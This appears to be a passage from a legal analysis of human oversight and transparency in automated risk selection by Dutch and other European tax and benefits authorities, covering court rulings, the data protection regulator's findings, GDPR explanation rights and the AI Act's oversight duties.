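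The model's history may also matter for older returns. In parliamentary questions published as Dijk and Van Rij (2024), the MP Dijk asked whether the tax administration had paused OB Negatief and two other models on 20 January 2021 and then resumed using them after an internal discussion. The question alone does not show that this happened, but a taxpayer disputing a return from those years has reason to ask which version of the model selected it, and on what date.

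### When unlawful selection affects the tax bill

X BV might still have lost even if it had shown that its selection for audit was unlawful. The Dutch Supreme Court (Hoge Raad) set the rule on unlawful selection on 10 December 2021 (ECLI:NL:HR:2021:1748). By then, many taxpayers had discovered that they were in the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, a register in which the tax administration recorded signs of possible fraud, and some argued that the administration could no longer correct their returns.

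The Supreme Court disagreed. An inspector must assess the tax that the law requires. If a deduction was wrong, the taxpayer owes the difference, no matter how the inspector came to look at her return. A fault in the selection, or in how the administration recorded her data, does not normally change the assessment.

The court made an exception for returns selected on a criterion that violates a fundamental right, such as the ban on discrimination by origin, sexual orientation or religion. The exception also applies if the administration recorded someone's data, or used the register, on such a basis. In these cases, the correction cannot stand, even if the return was wrong.

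If two shopkeepers each claimed €3,000 too much, the reason each was selected for audit could decide who has to repay it. If a model selected the first because her refund was unusually large, she has to repay the money even though no official understood the score. If an official selected the second because of his foreign origin, he can have the correction annulled, although he owes the same amount. That may look unfair to the first shopkeeper, but otherwise the state could discriminate in selecting people and still keep the money it recovered.

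Under this ruling, a taxpayer who proves only that nobody properly reviewed the flag probably cannot get the tax cancelled. She could argue that data protection is a fundamental right under the Charter, and the words "such as" leave some room for that. However, a Dutch court is unlikely to accept that every data protection breach falls within the exception, because little would then remain of the rule.

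The exception is also difficult to use, because the taxpayer seldom knows why the software chose her return. Once the taxpayer points to something concrete, such as a series of audits of businesses whose owners share a background, a court should at least require the inspector to explain the selection. The inspector may be unable to do so if the administration never recorded why it adopted a rule, which the regulator found in 2025 to be a common problem.

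### The regulator's doubts about more than 100 tools

The Dutch junior finance minister told parliament that the data protection authority has kept the tax administration under special supervision since 2024 (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2026). In March 2025 the authority asked for information about all the tools that select returns and taxpayers automatically. The administration replied in April that it used more than 100.

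The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, assessed the answers in a letter of 8 August 2025, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025). For more than half of the tools, the selection criteria were based on general experience or the administration had not documented the reasons for them. The administration did not seem to check regularly for discrimination. Human intervention did not always take place, and for some tools the administration did not know whether it did.

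General experience can help inspectors choose whom to audit. After twenty years of auditing restaurants, they may well know which ones under-declare their takings. But if a rule based on such experience singles out small shops that stay open late, it may mostly affect owners from one immigrant community. Without a written justification, nobody can tell whether the shops' record or the owners' background prompted the rule.

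The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens qualified its finding on human intervention in a footnote, accepting that an official does not always have to intervene beforehand, particularly if the final decision has no legal or similarly significant effect. But the administration could not say whether it was complying with the law for the tools where it did not know if an official intervened beforehand.

According to another footnote, the tax administration prefers the term "meaningful human contribution" for an official's part in making a decision, to distinguish it from the human review that someone can request afterwards. The distinction is sensible, and courts could use it too.

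The regulator asked for a plan by 1 December 2025. The administration had to test whether each tool met the conditions in the regulator's 2024 advice and whether it needed specific legislation after all. It had to test every new tool before using it. Under the resulting plan, teams with legal, technical and ethical expertise examine the individual selection rules, the tool as a whole and the process around it. Examining the process matters most for oversight because it covers what officials do after a selection and whether one flag leads to another. The plan's target date was the end of 2026.

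The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2026) gave its assessment of the plan in February 2026 and published it in March. It accepted that the tax administration needs automated risk selection to do its work, and warned that delays, including delays in changing the tools, could lead to heavier enforcement. Later in the year it named automated selection and the control of logging as priorities because they carried some of the greatest risks for citizens.

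By 11 November 2026, the Dutch tax administration had examined only 3 of its 100 algorithms, according to a headline from the newspaper *Trouw* in Drimble's *Belastingdienst hield tot dusverre slechts 3 van 100 algoritmes tegen het licht* (2026). With seven weeks left, it had almost no chance of meeting the target.

On the same day the government sent parliament the regulator's report *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026), which covers the period from 2024 to mid-2026. The tax administration failed on ten of the twelve points the regulator checked, according to Nieuws.nl's *Belastingdienst schendt privacyregels, oordeelt AP* (2026). It could not show that meaningful human intervention took place, and it did too little to prevent discrimination in its automated selection criteria. It also lacked adequate systems for logging who looks at which data, which makes human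 intervention harder to prove because access logs are one of the few ways to show that an official opened a file.

Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026) reports that the tax administration said it was looking for improvements it could make sooner, but that data protection would not be in order everywhere for several more years. Taxpayers will therefore receive assessments for some time from a process that the regulator considers inadequate.

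The administration says in the register that OB Negatief uses no data on ethnic origin, which reduces the risk of discrimination. Some risk remains because a business's sector or location can have much the same effect as its owner's origin, and measuring that effect requires some information about origin. In September 2026 the regulator accepted that the administration may use sensitive data to check for discrimination in exceptional cases, according to Monterie's *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* (2026).

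### Why a court can uphold an audit that a regulator's findings cast doubt on

The judgment on X BV and the regulator's findings are consistent. The court had to decide whether one company owed the tax in its assessments, while the regulator asked whether the administration could demonstrate that a hundred tools complied with the GDPR. If officials reviewed flags properly for 70 tools but not for the other 30, the regulator would be right to complain, and a court would be right to dismiss a case about one of the 70. In its August letter, the regulator made no finding that OB Negatief in particular lacked human review.

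The court and the regulator also worked from different evidence. The court had audit files on one company, while the regulator had the administration's answers about its tools, which described procedures rather than individual audits. An administration that cannot say in general whether officials intervene may still be able to prove that an inspector spent weeks on one company's books.

Courts mostly see the audits in which human involvement was greatest. Someone who receives a demand covering five years has good reason to hire a lawyer, and an inspector will usually have worked on such a case at length. But a freelancer who loses a €300 deduction after a two-minute check will probably just pay. A series of judgments in the administration's favour would therefore be weak evidence that the quick checks are properly overseen.

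Under the GDPR, the regulator can object to a selection tool because the administration cannot justify it, even if the resulting tax bills are correct. Under the Supreme Court's rule, a tax court that reaches the same view of the tool must normally still uphold a correct bill.

A taxpayer can nevertheless cite the regulator's findings as a good reason for a judge not to assume that the usual procedure worked, although they do not prove that anything went wrong in her case. She could ask the court to order the inspector to say which tool selected her, whether the administration has tested it, and who reviewed the flag. The administration should not cite the judgment on X BV to defend a tool that the court never considered.

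### Safeguards in Germany, Slovakia and France

The Dutch dispute is partly about the lack of a specific law. The legal basis listed in the register for OB Negatief consists of general statutes on tax and administration, the EU's VAT directive, the Archives Act and a chapter of the national budget. The court in The Hague found this basis sufficient. Other countries have legislated safeguards for tax selection, or their constitutional courts have required them. These national rules matter more because the AI Act's preamble excludes tax authorities' administrative tools from the Act's high-risk category for law enforcement.

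Section 88(5) of the German Tax Code (AO), in force since 2017, expressly allows tax offices to use automated risk management systems to decide which cases need further investigation. It sets four minimum requirements:

- The system must select enough cases at random for a full examination by officials.
- Officials must examine the points that the system flags.
- Officials must be able to choose cases for a full examination themselves.
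- The authorities must regularly review whether the system achieves its aims.

The first and third requirements mainly serve to catch evasion. In 2004 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down the tax on certain securities gains for 1997 and 1998 because the state enforced it so poorly that, in effect, only honest people paid. Equal taxation requires real checks, and if a model alone selected returns for audit, anyone who had worked out which returns it flags could safely file false ones.

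Random checks expose biased selection, and they also show whether the model finds errors more often than random selection would. Suppose officials find errors in 30 per cent of the flagged returns. If a random sample shows errors in 25 per cent of all returns, the model is only slightly better than random selection. If the sample shows 2 per cent, the model is finding errors at fifteen times the normal rate, and the tax office has a solid reason for its choice of whom to check. The Dutch regulator's complaint about criteria based on general experience is largely that nobody had produced this kind of evidence.

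The German rule has weaknesses too. It does not specify how many random checks are enough. An official has to examine the flagged point but not necessarily the rest of the return, so she may miss a fact elsewhere that explains it. The rule also prohibits the tax authorities from publishing details of the system if doing so could endanger equal and lawful taxation. After SyRI, though, an authority would take a considerable risk if it also withheld those details from the judge.

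In its 2021 *eKasa* judgment on cash-register data, Slovakia's Constitutional Court required express authorisation for risk scoring. The Dutch list of general statutes would probably not have met that requirement. The court also wanted transparency, a remedy for individuals, and supervision of the system as a whole, which meant examining its quality and errors both before the tax authority introduces it and while it is in use. The Dutch regulator has asked for something similar, but in the Netherlands the tools were already in use when testing began.

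France's Constitutional Council reviewed a more intrusive form of selection in decision 2019-796 DC of 27 December 2019. The 2020 budget law let the tax and customs authorities collect and automatically analyse what people publish on online platforms, as a three-year experiment that parliament later extended. They could use this data to look for undeclared businesses, for example, or people who falsely claimed to live abroad.

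The Council accepted that mass collection interferes with private life and may discourage people from expressing themselves online, but it upheld most of the law because of its limits. The authorities could collect only content that users had manifestly made public themselves and that anyone could see without logging in. They could not use facial recognition, and they had to delete sensitive data within five days and other irrelevant data within thirty.

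The human safeguard applied at the next stage, before the authorities could open criminal, tax or customs proceedings. They first had to assess the person's individual situation, and they could not base that assessment exclusively on the automated results. If the software finds holiday photographs that suggest a taxpayer lives in Nice rather than Geneva, an official has to look for other evidence, such as electricity bills, before opening proceedings.

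The "not exclusively" requirement is modest, because an official could claim to meet it by adding one trivial fact to the software's result. The Council reviewed the law before it took effect, so it could not examine how officials applied it. The duty to assess the person's own situation is more demanding, and a French taxpayer should rely on that duty if the file contains only what the software found about her.

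The Council struck down a provision that would have let the authorities also use the data to search for people who had failed to file a return within thirty days of a formal notice. The tax office had sent the notice and already knew that they had not filed, so it did not need mass collection to find out. The collection itself was disproportionate, so a human check would not have saved that part of the law.

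| Safeguard | Germany | Slovakia | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for the software | Express, in the Tax Code | Parliament must give it expressly | Express, for a limited experiment |
| Human check on a flag | An official examines the flagged points | Not required for every flag if people have another effective remedy | An official assesses the person's situation before any proceedings |
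| Checks on the system | Random examinations and regular review | Supervision of quality and errors before and during use | Evaluations for parliament and the data protection authority |

None of the three systems guarantees that officials check returns well. The German rule comes closest to letting a court assess their checks, because an office that examines random cases has figures to compare with its officials' results. If officials find errors in most flagged returns but an independent review confirms only half of those errors, the officials are probably agreeing with the software too readily. A Dutch court that wanted similar evidence about OB Negatief would have to ask the tax administration whether it had collected any.

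## Getting the reasons and records that show what the official did

Before a court can test an official's review, someone has to ask the authority for the records of that review. A request for "all information about the algorithm" is likely to get a general leaflet, so it is better to ask for specific items.

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The score, its main factors and the version of the model | What the system reported and what the official needed to check | Whether she checked it |
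| Selection rules and thresholds | Why the file reached an official, and whether that reason was lawful | What she made of the file |
| Work instructions and training material | What officials had to do, and whether they were free to disagree | Whether they followed the instructions |
| Access logs | Who opened which document, when and for how long | What that person thought, and any work by telephone or on paper |
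| The official's notes, with time stamps | Which facts she considered before the decision | Very little, if she wrote them after the objection |
| Override figures for her unit, at each level of score | Whether officials ever disagreed with the system | Whether they were right, and what happened in this case |

These records are most useful as evidence when read together. If the instructions tell officials to contact a claimant before suspending a benefit, and the log contains no letter or call, the court knows that the official skipped a step. The claimant should also ask for a picture of the official's screen. It may show a score of 0.81 as a number, as a red label or only as a position in a list, and each gives the official a different impression of the case.

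An authority has a month to answer an access request under the GDPR and can extend this by two months, but a Dutch claimant normally has only six weeks to object to a decision. She should object within that time, even if the records have not arrived, and add her arguments when they do. She should also ask the authority at once to preserve the logs, since many systems delete them after a fixed period.

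### What the authority must explain under the GDPR

The leading judgment on explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). CK, the customer who could not get a €10-a-month phone contract, wanted to know how the credit company had scored her. The company said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score indicating that she was very creditworthy. This information did little to explain why she had failed the credit check.

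An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had told CK too little. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although it had disclosed nothing more since the ruling. She sued again, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her verify this, the company would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

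The Court of Justice has held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let the person understand which of her data the system used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court also cited the regulators' guidelines, under which a company need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm. A claimant therefore cannot count on obtaining source code under this article. An authority that sends her source code has still not given the required explanation, and it cannot refuse to give one because its model is too complicated.

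The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed her result. For the woman in the shared house, the benefits office might write that her file scored 0.81 because five adults have registered at her address, that it would have scored 0.46 with two, and that officials examine files above 0.70. She would then know to send her tenancy agreement. But such an explanation covers only the factors the office chooses to vary. If the model also gives weight to her country of birth, an explanation that varies only the number of adults will not show this.

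The word "actually" is useful to claimants because an authority's description of how its system is supposed to work does not answer their question if the system worked differently in their case. The Court held that if the real profile differed from the one the company had sent CK, the company had to explain the difference.

The company had also relied on trade secrets. Austrian law generally excluded access where it would compromise such a secret, and the Court held that the GDPR precludes such a rule. A company that thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the regulator or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and may order full or partial disclosure. A benefits office that bought its model from a supplier therefore cannot refuse access simply by citing a confidentiality clause.

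The judgment did not deal with fraud prevention, the usual reason authorities give for secrecy. Article 23 of the GDPR allows legislation to restrict access to protect taxation, social security and inspections, provided the restriction is proportionate and respects the essence of people's rights. When an authority relies on fraud prevention, a judge could sensibly use the same method as in the judgment and look at the material before deciding what the claimant may see, but the Court of Justice has not said so for such cases.

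### If the authority says that an official decided

The right to this explanation applies to automated decisions under Article 22. An authority that insists an official decided can refuse the explanation, and the claimant may need the withheld information to prove that the official did nothing. (Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation for some systems.)

The claimant can still use the ordinary right of access to personal data, which does not depend on Article 22. The Court of Justice of the European Union treated the profile that the credit company had produced as something CK could obtain through this right. A risk score about a claimant is also personal data, so she can ask for the score and the data behind it, however large the official's role was.

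The ordinary right of access also covers part of the access log. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21, 2023), a man who was both a customer and an employee of a Finnish bank wanted to know who had looked at his customer data. The Court of Justice held that he could learn when staff had consulted the data and for what purpose. He could learn their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and the bank had to take the employees' own rights into account. A benefit claimant seldom needs names, because the times alone can show whether anyone opened her file between the flag and the suspension.

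If an authority refuses to explain an automated decision because it says an official decided, the claimant can still rely on the duty to give reasons. If an official really decided, the authority should be able to state that official's reasons. If it can only repeat the score, it comes close to admitting that the decision was automated, in which case it owes the explanation it refused. A claimant can therefore ask for the official's reasons or, in the alternative, an explanation of the automated decision.

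### Dutch rulings on "black box" decisions

Dutch courts dealt with unexplained software before the Court of Justice did, and their starting point was whether the proceedings were fair. On 17 May 2017 the Council of State ruled on permits for farms whose emissions add nitrogen to protected nature areas (ECLI:NL:RVS:2017:1259). In one case, the province of Noord-Brabant had allowed a dairy farm in Someren to expand, and an environmental group appealed, according to a later ruling (Raad van State, 2018). The authorities relied on AERIUS, a program that calculates how much nitrogen a project will deposit.

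The group could not contest the calculation without knowing what had gone into it. The Council of State therefore required the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the software fully, in good time and on their own initiative. Benhadi (2019) remarked in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* that legal journals had written a good deal about the nitrogen rulings but overlooked this part.

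The Dutch Supreme Court brought the principle into tax law on 17 August 2018 (ECLI:NL:HR:2018:1316). A property owner disputed the taxable value that a municipality had calculated with a model, and at first the municipality's official could only refer to the computer for the prices per square metre. Parket bij de Hoge Raad's *ECLI:NL:PHR:2023:1012* (2023), an advisory opinion by Advocate General Koopman, quotes the central passage. Under that passage, an authority does not have to produce information that it cannot consult itself. But if a decision results "wholly or partly" from an automated process and the person wants to check the choices, data and assumptions, the authority must make them understandable and verifiable, even if nobody has yet written them down. Otherwise the two sides would not be on an equal footing in court.

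The ruling is more useful than Article 15(1)(h) in many benefit and tax cases because it includes the words "wholly or partly". Under that wording, a claimant can ask how the software reached its result without first proving that the official played no meaningful part.

Koopman also thought that if the authority cannot or will not explain, the natural answer is for the judge to correct the imbalance through the burden of proof or the weight given to the evidence. His own case was about a school that the tax official valued at about €10.2 million and the owner at about €7.9 million. The difference came from percentages in a national valuation guide, and neither Koopman nor the owner could find the observations behind them. He proposed that an owner who accepts the guide but says her building is unusual should have to prove what is unusual about it. If she disputes the percentages, the official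 should have to prove them.

A court could divide the burden of proof in a fraud case the same way. If a claimant accepts that five adults at one address can indicate a shared household, but says hers is a lodging house, the court can reasonably expect her to produce the lease. If she denies that the number of adults indicates anything, the authority should have to justify the indicator. This is an analogy, because Koopman's opinion is about valuation and only advises the Supreme Court.

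### The duty to file every document in the case

The rulings on black boxes give claimants access to the system's assumptions. To get the official's own notes and logs, a Dutch claimant can rely on Article 8:42 of the General Administrative Law Act, which obliges an authority to send the court all documents relating to the case. Article 7:4 lets her inspect them earlier, during the objection. Whether a document relates to the case depends partly on what the parties dispute. If she argues only about the amount of rent she pays, the authority may fairly leave out its access logs. A claimant who doubts that anyone reviewed the flag should therefore say so expressly.

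The Dutch tax administration reviewed court rulings from 2025 after the inspectorate for taxes, benefits and customs published a report on how authorities inform the courts. Its *Aanpak en uitkomsten jurisprudentieonderzoek inzake artikel 8:42 Awb* found 60 rulings in which the parties disputed whether the administration had met its duty to inform the court. The courts found a breach in 13, found none in 45 and left the question open in 2. Of the 13 breaches, 6 had no consequence, 6 meant the administration had to pay court fees, legal costs or both, and one led the court to annul an additional assessment.

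These figures do not show how often the administration withholds documents. A court can rule on a missing document only if somebody suspects it exists, and a taxpayer who never learns that software selected her will not ask for the score. The count also leaves out benefits, customs and local taxes, so a benefit claimant can learn little from it about her own chances.

An authority can ask the court for permission to withhold a document or show it only to the judges. Separate judges, sitting as a secrecy chamber, decide whether the authority's reasons are good enough. The tax administration counted 51 such decisions in 2025. If the chamber agrees that only the court may see the document, the court needs the other party's consent to base its judgment on it. The taxpayer must therefore choose between letting the judges rely on a document she has never read and having them decide without it.

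### Source code in Spain and Sweden

Freedom of information law is another way to get these records, and people can use it without having a case of their own. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2018), the Dutch government told parliament that third parties could in principle use the openness law of the time to request the instructions given to a government computer. The most important judgment on such a request comes from Spain.

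BOSCO is a program that checks whether a household qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable consumers. In 2018, Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked the responsible ministry for information about the program. Spain's transparency council granted access to the technical specification, the test results and other documents on how BOSCO works, but not to the source code.

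Two courts upheld the refusal. They accepted that copyright protected the code, and relied on a report by a government IT manager who warned that attackers could study it for unknown flaws and might use BOSCO to reach connected tax and social security databases, or data on disability and gender violence. The appeal court agreed with the State that the program was only a tool, and that anyone it turned down could still challenge the resulting decision. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) called the copyright argument an excuse.

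On 11 September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) ruled for Civio in *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025). It weighed the competing interests and held that the ministry should provide the source code. The court regards access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against authorities, not merely a principle of good government.

The State's argument about individual appeals was weak. A family that the program wrongly refuses cannot see that the programmer misread the rule for every family of that type, and many such families will assume that the computer is right. The State's security argument was stronger, but Civio had a sensible answer. At the hearing it asked, as a fallback, for only the part of the code that makes the decision, so that it could compare the conditions there with those in the law. A court reviewing a benefit decision would rarely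 need more than that if the program applies fixed rules.

BOSCO is a weaker precedent for disclosing fraud models. The conditions for the discount are already published in legislation, so the code reveals no additional way to cheat. An authority with a risk model can argue that disclosing its thresholds would help people avoid detection.

In the Swedish case about Trelleborg's social assistance software, the municipality called the source code a trade secret. Biber reports that the administrative court of appeal rejected this claim and held that the principle of public access fully covered the code. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare*, an analysis of the code brought little transparency but revealed that the personal data of hundreds of people had wrongly become public.

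A right to the code also does not include a right to a working program. *HFD 2024 not. 35* (2024), a notice from Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court (Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen), describes a case in which someone asked an appeal court to display programs from a case file on a screen in compiled form, the form a computer runs. The appeal court had only the readable source code and did not use the software needed to compile it, so it had no compiled version to show.

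Source code shows whether the program waits for an official's approval before it issues a decision or goes ahead unless somebody stops it. If the program waits, the code cannot show what the official did before approving the decision.

### When disclosure could help people evade detection

Authorities' main objection to disclosure is that people who know how a fraud model works will adapt to it. Suppose a tax office has an official review every refund claim above €5,000. If it publishes that threshold, a dishonest trader can split a false claim of €5,200 into two of €2,600, and no official will review either.

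Under France's code on relations between the public and the administration, someone who receives an individual decision based on an algorithm can ask which data the authority used and where they came from, which parameters and weights it applied to her case, and which operations the system carried out. The authority must also state how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision, which comes unusually close to requiring an account of what the official did. But the authority may withhold information if disclosure would hamper the detection or prevention of offences, and a fraud score easily fits that exception.

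The objection that disclosure would help people game the system is sound for exact thresholds and for behaviour that people can easily change. It is much less convincing for facts such as age or the number of children in a household, which people cannot change or are unlikely to change just to lower a risk score. France's family benefits fund has published the code of its current scoring model, so at least one large authority considered the risk acceptable.

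An authority can keep a model secret from the public and still show it to the judge. The Dutch State withheld the SyRI risk model even from the court, and lost partly for that reason. A court can inspect a model in confidence, but the claimant then cannot correct errors she is not allowed to see. Judges may also need help to find a fault in a statistical model, and can appoint an expert, as the Vienna court did. A judge who accepts the authority's description of a secret model without checking it is not reviewing the decision thoroughly. De Poorter and Goossens argue in *Effectieve rechtsbescherming bij algoritmische besluitvorming in het bestuursrecht* that thorough judicial review becomes essential as officials become less involved in decisions.

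An authority can also release statistics, except on very small groups, where the figures might identify someone. The share of flags that turned out to be wrong, the override rate at each score level and the results for different groups all help a court assess the officials' review, without revealing which threshold a fraudster would have to stay under.

The objection hardly applies to the records of one official's work. Knowing that an official opened a file at 10:02 and closed it at 10:03 does not help anyone plan a fraud. If an authority cites fraud prevention as a reason to withhold its access log, the court should ask how someone could misuse it. The official's privacy is a more plausible concern, but the authority can replace her name with a code. If her notes mention a sensitive indicator, the authority can black out that line.

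### Explaining a score and proving a judgment

An authority can explain its model well and still have no evidence that anyone considered the claimant's case. The letter about the five adults and the score of 0.81 would probably satisfy *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but software could have calculated the score, stopped the payments and sent the letter without any official knowing about the woman.

Conversely, suppose the file contains a note from 24 March in which an official records that the woman rents one of five rooms, has her own lease and pays her landlord directly, and concludes that she does not share a household. That is good evidence of a real judgment, even if nobody can explain how the model weighed her address. The unexplained score may still be a problem with the selection, because the authority used it to pick her out.

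Courts could once treat a detailed, personal statement of reasons as a sign that someone had read the file. That inference is now much less safe, because a language model can write a fluent paragraph about the claimant's lease and landlord in seconds. A lawyer should ask whether software drafted the reasons and, if so, request the earlier drafts. If the official corrected the draft or added a fact, that is better evidence that they read the file than if they accepted it unchanged.

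What the software did is also easier to establish years later than what the official thought. *Reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Algemene wet bestuursrecht*, a Dutch government discussion paper, stresses that an authority must be able to reconstruct the rules and facts behind a decision if it is to prepare and justify it properly. If the authority kept the data and the right version of the model, it can run the case again years later and get the same score. The court could call the official as a witness to explain her reasoning, but if she handled 140 files that day, she is unlikely to remember this one.

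## Human oversight duties under the AI Act

The GDPR's ban on automated decisions applies only if no official really took part. The AI Act also covers systems that merely advise an official. It classes AI systems used for certain listed purposes as high-risk. This classification requires that people be able to oversee the systems effectively, but does not prohibit them.

An authority that proves its official judged the case avoids Article 22 of the GDPR but not the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not affect whether a system falls within a listed purpose.

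These duties do not bind benefits offices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The regulation is already in force, unlike the separate proposal to reword Article 22.

### What suppliers and authorities have to do

Article 14 of the AI Act binds the provider, the body that develops a system or has it developed and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The provider must build the system so that the people who oversee it can:

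- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

The second item is about automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that no earlier EU law names a cognitive bias. But the provider only has to make awareness possible, and the warnings in the European hiring and lending experiment suggest that awareness may change little. Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the duty falls on the provider, although some causes of the bias lie in the office that uses the system. For example, a provider cannot give an official more than four minutes per file.

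Article 26 requires the deployer, the body that uses the system, such as a benefits office, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements are close to what regulators already expect of meaningful human intervention. "Support" arguably includes enough time, though the article does not mention caseloads.

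The office must also keep the system's logs for at least six months if it controls them. It must tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. This may be the most valuable duty for claimants, who often never learn that software selected them. An authority that builds its own model is both provider and deployer, so it is responsible if the screen shows only a red label.

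Under Article 27, a public body must assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before first using the system. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, what harm they may suffer, how people will oversee the system and what the body will do if something goes wrong. *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act* (Kastanas and Pavlidis, 2025) notes that many member states' authorities have not usually had to do this in advance. The Digital Omnibus on AI lets the body reuse relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment. A claimant can compare the assessment with what happened. A contradiction is easy to prove if, for example, the body wrote that officials would see the reason for every flag but the screen shows none.

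Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The right applies if a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

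The right to this explanation is not limited to solely automated decisions, so an authority cannot refuse it merely because an official made the decision. The authority can still argue that the official relied on something other than the system's output, such as a missing tenancy agreement. National law may also restrict the right, for instance to protect fraud investigations, if the restriction complies with EU law.

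### Whether the Act bans fully automated decisions

In *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, De Bellis compares how eleven legal systems would treat several hypothetical cases, including a tax demand issued by an algorithm. She writes that the AI Act makes fully automated decisions unlawful. If she were right, a claimant could win just by showing that an AI system had decided alone, even where national law allowed such decisions.

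Full automation is not among the practices that Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system, not that someone approve each result. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare an official who has to approve every decision to a gate, because nothing happens without her, and an overseer to a switch, because the process runs unless the overseer intervenes.

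Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 requires the switch. An official who monitors thousands of automated decisions and can step in when one looks wrong might meet the requirement without approving any of them, but an official who approves every file without thinking would not.

The AI Act does not seem to ban automated decisions on social benefits, because the European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that itself generates the decision on a person's eligibility. Article 14(5) requires two people to verify a result, but only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces.

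The AI Act does not itself authorise automated decisions. Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from two provisions on special uses of personal data. So a benefits office that meets every duty in the AI Act still needs a law authorising automated decisions if no official really decides.

### Welfare fraud detection and the financial fraud exception

Annex III of the AI Act lists the high-risk purposes. Point 5(a) covers AI systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to assess people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Point 5(b) covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud.

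In one of De Bellis's cases, an algorithm flags someone on unemployment benefit as a potential fraudster. The person must prove that they were unemployed or repay the money with a penalty. De Bellis accepts that the system looks high-risk at first sight, but concludes that the financial fraud exception "definitively" removes it from the list of high-risk systems. The oversight duties would then not apply, and the claimant could not demand an explanation under Article 86. The Act would offer little protection in the kind of case that caused the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

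The better reading is that point 5(a) still applies, because the fraud-detection exception is part of the sentence on creditworthiness and point 5(a) has no similar exception. Recital 58, which explains both points, mentions fraud detection in connection with financial services. It also stresses how dependent people are on the authorities that pay their benefits.

The European Commission's draft discusses a case very close to De Bellis's, in which an AI system flags sickness benefit applications that show signs of fraud and a case handler then assesses whether the claim is fraudulent. The draft classifies this system as high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. It also treats later checks that lead to repayment as assessments of eligibility, so an authority cannot easily argue that point 5(a) protects only new applicants. Its typical example of the fraud exception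 is software that detects forged documents, such as bank statements, in credit applications.

One passage of the draft does support De Bellis. When discussing life and health insurance, the Commission says that, according to recital 58, fraud detection systems should generally not count as high-risk. An authority can quote this, but it overstates the recital. In the same paragraph, the Commission also reasons that insurance systems remain high-risk because the point on insurance has no fraud exception. Point 5(a) has no fraud exception either, so the same reasoning would apply to the systems it covers.

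The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question. The final version was due by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

### Preparatory tasks and profiling

De Bellis has a second argument, based on Article 6(3). Under that article, a listed system is not high-risk if it only does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
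- improves the result of work that a human has finished
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment.

She suggests that fraud detection could fall under either of the last two. SCHUFA made a similar argument about its credit scores.

The European Commission interprets these exceptions narrowly. A preparatory task organises information without assessing the person, for example by translating an application or finding the relevant legal provisions. Scoring a file or recommending an outcome is more than preparatory. The exception for patterns of decisions is meant for software that checks officials' completed work for inconsistencies, not software that looks for suspicious claimants.

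A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it only performs a preparatory task. A fraud model that predicts whether a claimant is honest is profiling. Software that only finds duplicate applications probably does not profile anyone, so it could qualify for an exception. An authority cannot avoid this rule by splitting the work between modules, because the Commission would treat a module that matches addresses and another that scores the matches as one system.

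The draft exempts a chatbot that gives an official facts from the file, such as the claimant's age. If the chatbot answers legal questions about the claimant's specific case, the draft treats it as high-risk, even though the official remains responsible for the decision.

The provider judges for itself whether an exception applies, but must document its reasoning and register the system. The Digital Omnibus on AI simplified registration but kept both duties. If an authority says that its listed system is not high-risk, the claimant should ask the court to obtain the provider's documented reasoning.

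### Tax authorities and software with fixed rules

Annex III does not list tax assessment, and the draft guidelines exclude even tax remission from the public benefits covered by point 5(a). Under Recital 59, AI systems intended for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. A model that selects VAT returns, such as OB Negatief, therefore probably falls outside the high-risk duties. De Bellis reaches the same result for her tax case through the financial fraud exception, which is unnecessary because Annex III does not list tax assessment.

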